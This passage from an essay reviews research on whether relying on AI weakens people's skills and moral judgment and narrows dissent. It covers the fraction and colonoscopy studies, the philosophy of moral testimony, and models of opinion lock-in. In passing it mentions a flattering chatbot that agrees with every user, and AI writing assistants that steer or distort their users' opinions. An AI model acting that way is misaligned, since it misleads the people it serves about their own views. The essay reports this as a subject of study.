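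On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%. The control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

But the two groups may not have been comparable by then. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Almost anyone with GPT-5 in the sidebar could solve three. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions probably stayed in the AI group. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from who was excluded rather than from any effect of using AI.

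The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the last three problems. The gap shrank to six points, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%, but it is still unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

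The losses were concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who had asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is harmful. People who dislike fractions, for example, may be more likely to ask for the answer. The remaining 12% of the AI group, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems. A similar hidden difference could explain part of why the people who asked for answers did worse.

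In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about reading passages from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. They answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. This is the closest of the three experiments to judging values, because readers have to work out what someone is arguing before they can disagree with it.

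These results don't show that people lost an ability they had before. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while people who copied the answers had not. In the second experiment, people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the last three problems than on the easy ones at the start, while the control group's score barely changed. Missed practice would explain that drop as well as a lost skill would. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so we don't know whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

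Their explanation for the skipping is more troubling, though they didn't test it. If an AI answers in seconds, people may come to expect problems to take seconds. Working alone then feels slower than it used to, so they hand more problems to the AI, and the expectation grows stronger. Moral questions can take years, and a woman used to quick answers might find it hard to stay undecided for long about whether to forgive her father.

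### Word problems before and after ChatGPT

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. They work at the University of California, Irvine, and at the publisher McGraw Hill, whose mathematics platform ALEKS serves more than four million students a year. The study compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back, but a graph problem is harder to hand over because she has to read a plot and move things around on the screen.

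Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems changed in roughly the same way. Over the next eleven quarters, time on word problems fell relative to time on graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It didn't detectably change among fifth graders, who are about ten years old and have less freedom to use chatbots.

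To check whether students had just become faster at word problems, the researchers used 12 million response times from a college placement test that some students take under supervision. The time spent on word problems again fell relative to graph problems among unsupervised students, but not among supervised ones.

They then looked at what students remembered, using 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised tests. The odds of solving a word problem (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have got 60% right before would now get about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A worse curriculum or weaker students can't easily explain both results, because either would have lowered scores on both kinds of test.

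The 25% fall is a rough estimate, and the data fit anything from 2% to 44%. The study also didn't observe anyone using AI. Its data on study time and test results come from different groups of students, so it can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who forgot. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns the platform.

Other studies have found similar results, however. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better than the others while practising mathematics, but 17% worse in an exam without it. In *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, Rogelberg (2026) reports a similar pattern among more than 26,000 Chinese high school students.

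Most of these students probably never acquired the skill, rather than losing it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people develop a capacity by attempting something, failing and revising, so an assistant that does this for a learner may stop the capacity from forming. For values, this may be worse than losing a skill, because an official who never learned to notice lonely applicants won't miss the ability.

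### Doctors who look for polyps

Studies of colonoscopy test doctors who are already skilled at it. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they used AI for only some patients, and the figure for those examined without it was 22.4%.

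The drop would be remarkably fast if AI caused all of it, because each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the patients differed slightly between the two periods, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou thinks such differences may explain some of the result even after statistical adjustment. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

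A Norwegian trial found no overall loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results before and after AI were about the same. Individually, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

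The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so perhaps they never came to rely on it and lost no skill. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because their ranges overlap. For the experienced Norwegians, the data fit anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a range of 11% to 47%.

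AI may even help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

Looking for polyps resembles moral perception more than doing fractions does, because the doctor has to notice something before she can reason about it. Zhou, like Pedersen and colleagues, mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when AI marked polyps for them. An official in B who reads an applicant's score before visiting might likewise look around the kitchen less. The cases differ because a second colonoscopy can reveal a polyp the first doctor missed, but a second examination can't settle what an old man deserves.

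### What students report about themselves

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely. Students whose routine use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on wanting to understand the material. Experience with AI didn't protect students, and those who were confident with computers and enjoyed new technology were more prone to these effects.

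Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, although their title suggests that AI changed how the students think. They questioned each student only once. Students who never liked reflecting may have been the first to use a chatbot for their coursework. Or something else, such as a night job, may leave students with too little time to reflect and also lead them to rely on AI. Questioning the same students every term would at least show whether the AI use or the lack of reflection came first.

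Self-reports are also a weak measure of reflection, because a student has to reflect to notice that she reflects less than she used to. If she has stopped checking whether she understands things, she may honestly report that she understands them well, and the survey will miss some of the loss. The survey could also exaggerate the loss, because heavy users have often heard that AI makes people lazy and may describe themselves that way.

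Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which a fifth relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. Philosophy courses are among the few places where a university teaches people to examine their values. More than half of the students who had clearly used AI denied it.

Some surveys only measure how worried people are. Scientific American reports one in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but the survey doesn't show how many of them have lost skills.

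### How much of this is about moral reasoning?

These studies tested people on fractions, reading, word problems and finding polyps, or asked students about their study habits, so they provide no direct evidence that relying on AI makes people worse at moral reasoning. Neither do the experiments with moral dilemmas or Sharma and colleagues' data on people who ask an AI for moral verdicts.

Even the evidence about other kinds of thinking is recent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical studies, but only 21 were about modern AI tools, and most of those relied on self-reports. Its searches were only for harmful effects, and the main one ended in August 2025, so the review doesn't include the experiments of 2026.

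Whether people would lose moral judgment in the same way therefore depends on what kind of ability it is. If it needs practice, as finding polyps does, people could lose it by leaving it to AI.

### Moral skill as something people practise

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that moral judgment needs practice. She takes the word "deskilling" from studies of industrial work, where machines took over tasks that had required a craftsman's skill. Following Aristotle, she holds that people become good through repeated practice in the right conditions, until they can tell what a situation calls for. If machines take over the activities through which people learn this, people may stop learning it. One of her examples is robots that care for old or sick people. A daughter who looks after her father learns to be patient and to tell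 when he wants help and when he wants to be left alone. She might not learn these things if a robot did the work.

Vallor doesn't think technology always has this effect. It can also give people more opportunity to practise. A robot that lifts the father out of bed could leave the daughter with enough strength to talk to him.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take a similar view of moral judgment. They argue that a good person usually sees what to do without applying rules, because experience has trained her to notice what matters. In their main example, from the military, a targeting system may correctly identify someone as an enemy soldier whom an army may legally kill, yet miss something that would make a good officer hesitate. They use this to argue that such systems need users with well-trained judgment. If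 Vallor is right, however, an officer who leaves most of these decisions to the system will have fewer chances to train that judgment.

Moral judgment should be harder to lose than most professional skills, because people practise it all day with their children, colleagues and neighbours, whereas a doctor reads colonoscopies only at work. Someone who asks a chatbot about every quarrel with her sister still has to face her sister at dinner. Everyday practice gives less protection to judgments that people make only at work, such as deciding which strangers deserve care.

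### Taking someone's word for it

Another argument is that people miss something even if the advice they follow is correct. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. She doesn't think them through. A friend she rightly trusts tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

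Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which on Hills's account is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Eleanor can't say whether wearing leather is wrong, because she doesn't know why eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks that people need this understanding to act well for the right reasons, and that nobody can get it just by taking someone's word.

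People also need these abilities to judge a change in values. If Eleanor's friend is mistaken about meat, Eleanor cannot tell. If she also asked her friend about leather, she might get another correct answer, but she would be just as unable to check it.

Hills doesn't object to advice that a person thinks about and makes her own. An AI could explain that animals suffer and why this might matter, and Eleanor could then work out for herself what follows for leather. This is like asking for a hint rather than the answer. But Eleanor could hear the reasons without understanding them. She would show that she understood by applying them to a case the AI hadn't mentioned.

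Some philosophers defend deferring to others on moral questions. Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that good people often ask others what to do because they know their own judgment may be unreliable. A man deciding whether he has treated his brother fairly may do better to trust a friend than himself. This is right, so Eleanor hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. But her trust is reasonable partly because other people have thought about the question and would notice if her friend talked nonsense. Nobody would notice if they all asked the same friend and stopped there.

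### Skills nobody needs to judge with

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reply that many lost skills, such as steering by the stars, matter little. Someone who can't do long division can still tell whether a tax is unfair, and the sceptic can ask why handing thinking to AI should be different.

The answer depends partly on whether people hand AI a single step or the whole problem. Rismanchian and colleagues use Shaw and Nave's distinction between offloading and "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. A student who offloads arithmetic to a calculator still decides what to multiply and whether the result makes sense, but skips both decisions when pasting the whole problem into a chatbot.

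Liu and colleagues reply that other skills can depend on ones people might happily leave to a machine. Children who don't master fractions will struggle with algebra, and people who can't read closely can't reason critically about what they read. This is convincing for reading, since a person who can't follow a long argument can't find the flaw in it. The argument is weaker for fractions, but a citizen of B who doesn't understand percentages can't tell from the published figures whether the ranking now turns away more people who live alone.

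So the sceptic is right about only some skills. One test is whether a person without the skill could still notice that a value was mistaken and explain why. An official in B who lets the AI add up an applicant's weekly hours of care could easily still do both, and she might use the time she saves to visit more people. An official who lets the AI decide which applicants are lonely probably couldn't after a few years.

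### When AI behaves well on people's behalf

AI could also make a society's values worse without anyone losing a skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which an AI that makes people behave morally could help selfish people multiply.

In the model, strangers meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. In Ao and Wu's numerical example, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Selfish people care only about these earnings, so they always cheat. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so they value cooperating with a cooperator at 6 and cheating one at 5. But nobody can see what type a stranger is, and with these numbers conditional cooperators will cooperate only if at least half the population is like them.

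Suppose 40% are. Without AI, everyone cheats and earns 1. Since both types earn the same, neither spreads, and the cooperators stay at 40%.

In the model, everyone can then choose an AI to act for them. One kind can do anything its user wants, while the "moral" AI can only cooperate. Each side can see which kind it is facing. Choosing the moral AI makes a cooperator's good intentions believable, so other cooperators cooperate in return, while selfish people take advantage. 70% of cooperators choose the moral AI. Cooperators earn 1.31 on average and selfish people earn 2.12. Both groups earn more on average than before, but selfish people gain more.

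Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more gradually becomes more common, so the cooperators' share falls. As it falls, the moral AI becomes less useful because its users meet more cheats. People stop using it when the cooperators' share reaches (P − S)/(R + b − S), where P is what each side earns when both cheat, S is what a victim earns, R is what each earns when both cooperate, and b is the cooperators' extra satisfaction. Here that share is one sixth, so by the time everyone goes back to cheating, cooperators have shrunk from 40% of the society to about 17%.

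The result depends heavily on the assumptions that people meet at random, meet only once, and can't refuse to deal with each other. Ao and Wu also consider what happens if people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing his AI. In one possible outcome, everyone uses the moral AI, including the selfish, because nobody will deal with them otherwise. Both types then earn 3, and the cooperators stop dwindling. But in other possible outcomes, the selfish still do better.

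Two smaller changes have opposite effects. If people can't always see which AI they are facing, the moral AI loses its appeal sooner, and the share of cooperators stops falling at a higher level. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user cheat, it stays attractive for longer, and the share of cooperators can fall further.

In real life, people often deal with the same person again, remember who cheated them and warn their friends. A real AI with moral constraints could also refuse to pay a seller who never delivers, without cheating anyone. The model is therefore a better warning about AI that has to cooperate with everyone than about AI that behaves decently. Ao and Wu also offer no evidence that people's preferences are changing in this way.

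The model's result also differs from what Vallor fears. When the decline ends, everyone earns 1, and anyone can see that they would all be better off earning 3. People can still judge their situation, but fewer of them would rather cooperate than cheat someone who trusts them.

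## Does AI reduce the number of dissenting views?

Even people who reason well can miss a mistaken value if nobody around them disagrees. AI could reduce disagreement by giving millions of people similar advice or by changing how their opinions come across. It could also help dissenters make a better case.

### What a dissenter adds

A dissenter who is right can correct everyone else. In *Minority Influence Theory*, which summarises decades of research, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that dissenters also help when they are wrong, because they make other people think more widely. On her account, people who find that most others disagree with them consider only their own view and the majority's. When only one or two others disagree, they reconsider the matter from several sides.

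*Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and named the first three-letter word they noticed. Everyone chose the word in capitals, NOW. Some people then heard that a minority of their group had read the capitals backwards and seen WON, while others heard that a majority had. Everyone then looked for as many words as possible in new strings. People who had heard about a majority copied its backward reading but found fewer words in other ways, so they did no better than people who had heard of no disagreement. Those who had heard about a minority read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

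In the 1990 study, 66 female students in groups of four listened to three short lists of words and wrote down the category they noticed first, which was always fruit. After all three lists, some heard that one person in their group had noticed birds first each time, and others heard that three people had. All the students then tried to remember all 42 words. Those with a single dissenter recalled 60%, those with a dissenting majority recalled 39%, and those who heard nothing about the others recalled 48%. When students heard about disagreement over the first list only, it made no clear difference whether one person or three had dissented. In a second experiment, an inconsistent dissenter didn't improve recall either.

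These groups were small, and remembering words is very different from judging values. Noticing birds first also isn't a mistake, so this experiment doesn't test whether dissenters who are wrong can help. Another of the earlier experiments, in which people looked for figures hidden in drawings, comes closer to testing that. People who heard a minority's answers found correct ones that the minority had not proposed, so they must have been doing more than copying. Similarly, an assessor in B who overrates loneliness might prompt her colleagues to look around an applicant's kitchen again and notice that he isn't eating.

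### Agreeing too early

Dissenters also produce evidence by continuing to do what everyone else has given up. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a model that Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain with an example about doctors. An old drug, A, works half the time. A new drug, B, works either slightly more or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. The model then repeats three steps:

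1. Doctors who are more than 50% confident in B prescribe it, and the others prescribe A.
2. Each doctor treats a number of patients and counts how many recover.
3. Each doctor updates her confidence using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with.

Everyone already knows how well A works, so only patients who take B provide new information. If all the doctors return to A, they stop learning about B and never find out that they were wrong.

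Suppose B really works 60% of the time, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 60% or 40%. A doctor who is 60% confident that B is better gives it to ten patients, and four recover. A result at least this bad happens about one time in six. It lowers her confidence to 40%, so she goes back to A. If she tells only two colleagues, the other doctors will keep testing B. If she tells everyone and they have no other new evidence, every doctor who was less than about 69% confident will give up B too.

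Zollman found that groups whose members had fewer contacts took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option. Rosenstock and her co-authors tried many more settings and found that this advantage appears only when learning is especially hard, because the group is small, each doctor sees few patients, and the two drugs are almost equally good. In easier conditions, having fewer contacts only slowed everyone down. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. The model therefore supports keeping some people working on the alternative until there is enough evidence, but not keeping people apart in general.

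Medical researchers made this mistake with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent specialist examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it didn't return for about thirty years. The idea was correct, and two Australians received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

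Values can't be tested like drugs, because counting recoveries can't show whether an old man deserves company. But people learn what a value is like largely from those who live by it. Once every official in B has stopped asking about loneliness, nobody there has recent experience of what happens when officials do ask. The results of living by a value are also slow to appear and hard to interpret, which makes Zollman's difficult conditions more relevant. But a society has many more members than the small groups in which he found the advantage.

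### Three ways to lose a dissenter

Suppose an assessor in B used to argue that loneliness should count for more, but her view no longer has any effect. She may have changed her mind, she may still believe it but keep quiet, or she may be saying it to people who don't listen. The last of these happened to John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

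These losses differ in how much they damage a society's ability to judge. If the assessor keeps quiet, an anonymous survey could still reveal what she thinks, and she could speak up under a different government. If nobody listens to her, her criticism is still available to anyone who starts listening. If she and everyone like her have changed their minds, nobody is left to make that criticism. But this may not be a loss, because a good argument may have persuaded them.

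### Models that learn from their users

AI could change dissenters' minds by repeating a common opinion until everyone accepts it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Companies train models on what people write and prefer. Those models then influence what their users write and prefer, and companies train the next models on the result. A user who mistakes the AI for an independent source counts her own opinion a second time when the AI repeats it.

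In one mathematical model, an AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. The users keep making new, slightly inaccurate measurements. They tell the AI their estimates, the AI combines them and announces the result, and the users adjust their estimates. The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's estimate as much as one's own.

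Suppose the AI has some confidence in an early estimate. Each user takes on λ₂ times that confidence, and the AI then takes back λ₁ times that amount from each user. After this round trip, the AI gets back its original confidence multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, although nobody has learned anything new. If the product is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each round trip, and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when both weights are only 0.1. With a product of 1.1, an early estimate counts more than 100 times as much after 50 round trips.

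The proof shows that the group will not settle on the exact truth, but not how far off it will be. If 100 people's early measurements happen to average close to the truth, the group could become overconfident about a number that is nearly right. The result also depends on how trust changes with group size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, which would exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

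The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing people. Each started with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who read all their opinions and announced a combined view. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in software instructed to trust the expert and given no new evidence, but people may be less suggestible.

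For a test on real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a site that offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree and calculated how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused mainly on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over about a year, the variety of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. At each of the three dates studied when the site switched to a new version of a model, the trend turned downward. A sudden turn is better evidence than a slow decline, because most other causes change gradually. But the evidence was weaker when the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other influences. All six measures suggested a decline, but only two results were unlikely to be due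 to chance, and the main measure's was not one of them.

Qiu and colleagues write that they don't know why variety dropped after the updates. People may have brought different questions to the new versions because those versions were good at different tasks. A more basic problem is that the measure tracks which concepts people write about, not what they think about them. A thousand users who disagree about abortion could score as very uniform because they all mention the same things. So although the study offers a theory of how dissenters might change their minds, its data don't show that any did.

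### Assistants that remember old values

A personal AI assistant could have nearly the opposite effect, by holding people to values they would otherwise have given up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, simulates 1,000 people who each have an assistant with a record of their values. People's values change as they explore, imitate their neighbours and learn from experience, while social conditions also change. The assistant pulls its user back towards the values in its record, which is always slightly out of date.

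In the simplest version of the model, people's values lag conditions by (α + λ)/(λw) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast its user learns from experience. With the study's standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), people are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant.

The delay gets worse if institutions respond to what people value. When people change slowly, institutions have less reason to change, which leaves people with fewer new things to learn from. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions adjust as fast as people learn, and the other settings stay the same, then compared with the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, a society would change half as fast without assistants and a third as fast with them.

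But in the model, the right thing to value is whatever fits current conditions. Its creators admit that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an assistant's bias towards past values could protect people from such changes. An official in B might benefit from an assistant that still remembered how much she used to care about loneliness, and that assistant would be a small source of dissent.

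The study also finds that groups with different needs can end up with the same average values, which suit none of them. In the basic model, this happens because people imitate one another. The assistants don't cause it, because when conditions are stable, each assistant's record of its user's values eventually matches them and the assistant no longer shifts those values. AI itself makes everyone more alike only in a version of the model where a developer gives all the assistants the same values.

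Personal AI assistants can leave people's views as varied as before while exposing each person to less disagreement. A flattering chatbot has this effect if it agrees with both its socialist and its conservative users. Qiu and colleagues likewise expect personalisation to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### Many people with similar advisers

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that if many people ask the same AI what to do, their decisions will be more alike than their own preferences would make them. They may also make the same mistakes.

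Suppose five officials in B each visit the same applicant, and each has a 20% chance of missing that he is lonely. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same AI adviser, which misses it only 10% of the time, each official does better, but in one case in ten all five miss it and none of them objects.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not think this outcome is inevitable, because it depends on how many companies supply the advice, how much their models differ, and how often people follow it. They note that most studies record whether people use AI or would be willing to, not whether they act on its advice. They also think AI could increase variety in some cases, for instance by giving marginalised people information they could not otherwise get.

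Using models from different companies may help only a little. In the experiment on value priorities, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards self-interest. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compares human discussion groups with groups of AI models, measuring how far apart their members' survey answers were before they talked. The average distance was about 18.8 for people and 6.5 for AI models. For groups that combined different families of models, it was still only 9.5.

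Variety among models also affects how often a dissenting model gives in. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that on panels of three similar AI judges, a judge that was right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, compared with 19% on more diverse panels. Discussion between models can also work well. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) finds that it reduced errors in four domains, by more than averaging the models' first answers would have. Groups of different models did well without anyone having to know beforehand which model was best. These results don't show what happens to human dissenters, but they would matter if B replaced its appeals panel with three copies of the same AI.

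### Writing with an assistant

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarises earlier experimental findings that writing with AI can make different people's texts more alike in wording and meaning, and can steer writers towards views the model tends to express.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, a few bullet points or just a rating of how strongly they agreed. Participants could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

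About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. They judged each text and its author on 29 attributes, including confidence, anger and education. On 22 of these, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike than the ones people had written alone.

With AI, however, the writers came across as about 4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and about 8 points more confident. So AI made people look less hesitant without making opposing sides look closer together. Someone in B who was torn about whether the state should pay for companionship would come across as more decided than she was. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about this didn't make them edit more or choose their own paragraph more often. All three models distorted people's opinions in largely the same ways, so switching to another company's model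 would not have helped much.

An assistant can also influence which ideas people write about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. As they typed, an assistant that the researchers had told to take one side suggested how to continue. Topics it suggested often appeared in the essays, including outside the passages people had accepted word for word. In interviews, 19 other writers said they felt in full control, though many described judging the assistant's suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own ideas.

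If thousands of people received the same suggestions, they would probably raise more of the same points and leave out more of the same objections. But Bhat and colleagues deliberately made their assistant one-sided so that its influence would be easier to see, so their experiment shows how an assistant could narrow a debate but doesn't measure how much ordinary assistants do.

### Keeping quiet and not being heard

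These studies can't show whether AI makes dissenters fall silent. Röttger and colleagues asked all their writers to give an opinion, and the records of the ChatGPT site contain only what people chose to type. But AI could plausibly have this effect by making everyone else's opinions look firm. A person with doubts may then think she is the only one and keep them to herself. Communities can keep up an unpopular custom for a similar reason, when each person wrongly believes that the others approve of it.

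There is more direct evidence about dissenting views that are expressed but overlooked. A government that receives thousands of comments on a proposal might ask an AI to summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) finds that when AI models rate how well different opinions are represented, they consistently score majority views higher than opinions whose holders describe them as minority views. Some difference is reasonable, since a summary should include what most people think. But rare comments may reveal a mistake. If 990 people in B like the ranking and ten describe the same kind of error, a useful summary has to mention that error.

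AI can also change how a complaint sounds. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI made writers seem friendlier, more hopeful and less angry. If the daughter in B used AI to write about her father, the officials might find her letter more pleasant to read, but also less urgent and easier to ignore. Elizabeth Anderson thinks complaints often have to disrupt things before powerful people take notice.

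The same experiment suggests that AI could help some dissenters to be heard. AI helped most when people's own writing was weak. Writers who seemed unusually unsure in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained about 3. AI also made people seem better educated and more likely to be native speakers of English. In follow-up experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers with slightly more money and moved 1.4 points further towards the writers' opinions on a 100-point scale.

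An immigrant in B who writes poor English might therefore persuade more readers of an unpopular view by using AI, although the researchers did not test unpopular views separately. But AI's paragraphs were clearly more persuasive than the writer's own only when they greatly changed how the writer came across, and were no more persuasive when they changed it little. So the opinion that persuades her readers might sound firmer than the one she holds.

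### Similar words and similar values

Similar wording is weak evidence that people share values. An AI could write one polite letter in favour of B's ranking and another against it, using many of the same phrases. Readers found the British writers' paragraphs more alike, but the writers had rated their agreement with each proposal before they saw the AI's version, so this doesn't show that their opinions had moved closer together.

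*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays can become more alike in their claims, themes and examples as well as their phrasing. Similar claims are better evidence of similar values than similar phrasing is, but people with different values can still make the same claim. Two people may both write that home care should be free, one because she thinks society owes it to old people and the other because it costs less than a hospital bed. Varied wording doesn't prove that values vary either, since a chatbot can express the same value in many ways.

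Changes in wording can change people's opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies this with a model in which AI rewrites what people post, so that others see a slightly different opinion from the one the writer holds. Suppose everyone starts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI makes every post read 0.1 higher than its writer's opinion. If people keep giving half the weight to their original opinion and half to what they read, they will all end up at 0.5 without anyone having offered a new argument, and their posts will read as 0.6.

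However, a shift like this doesn't make opinions less diverse. If everyone in a group moved up by 0.1, they would disagree as much as before. For the same reason, the experiment in which three chatbots made people's priorities more self-interested doesn't show that those people became more alike. The Hong Kong chatbot is a better example of how AI could reduce disagreement, because it pushed everyone towards the middle of the scale. If two friends who disagreed about the teacher with the ruler had each talked to it, they would probably have disagreed less afterwards.

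## How could such a change be recognised and kept open to challenge?

If two friends disagree less about the teacher with the ruler after talking to a chatbot, their new ratings don't show whether they learned something or just gave way. It would help to know whether they can judge a new case alone, explain the view they gave up, and change their minds again. Five questions of this kind can help to distinguish a self-sealing change from a contestable one, in a person or a country:

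1. Can people still judge without the AI or authority they have come to rely on?
2. Can they state the best case for the old value?
3. Are there judges who have not undergone the change?
4. Do objections still alter decisions?
5. Has anyone tried a reversal?

### Judging without the adviser

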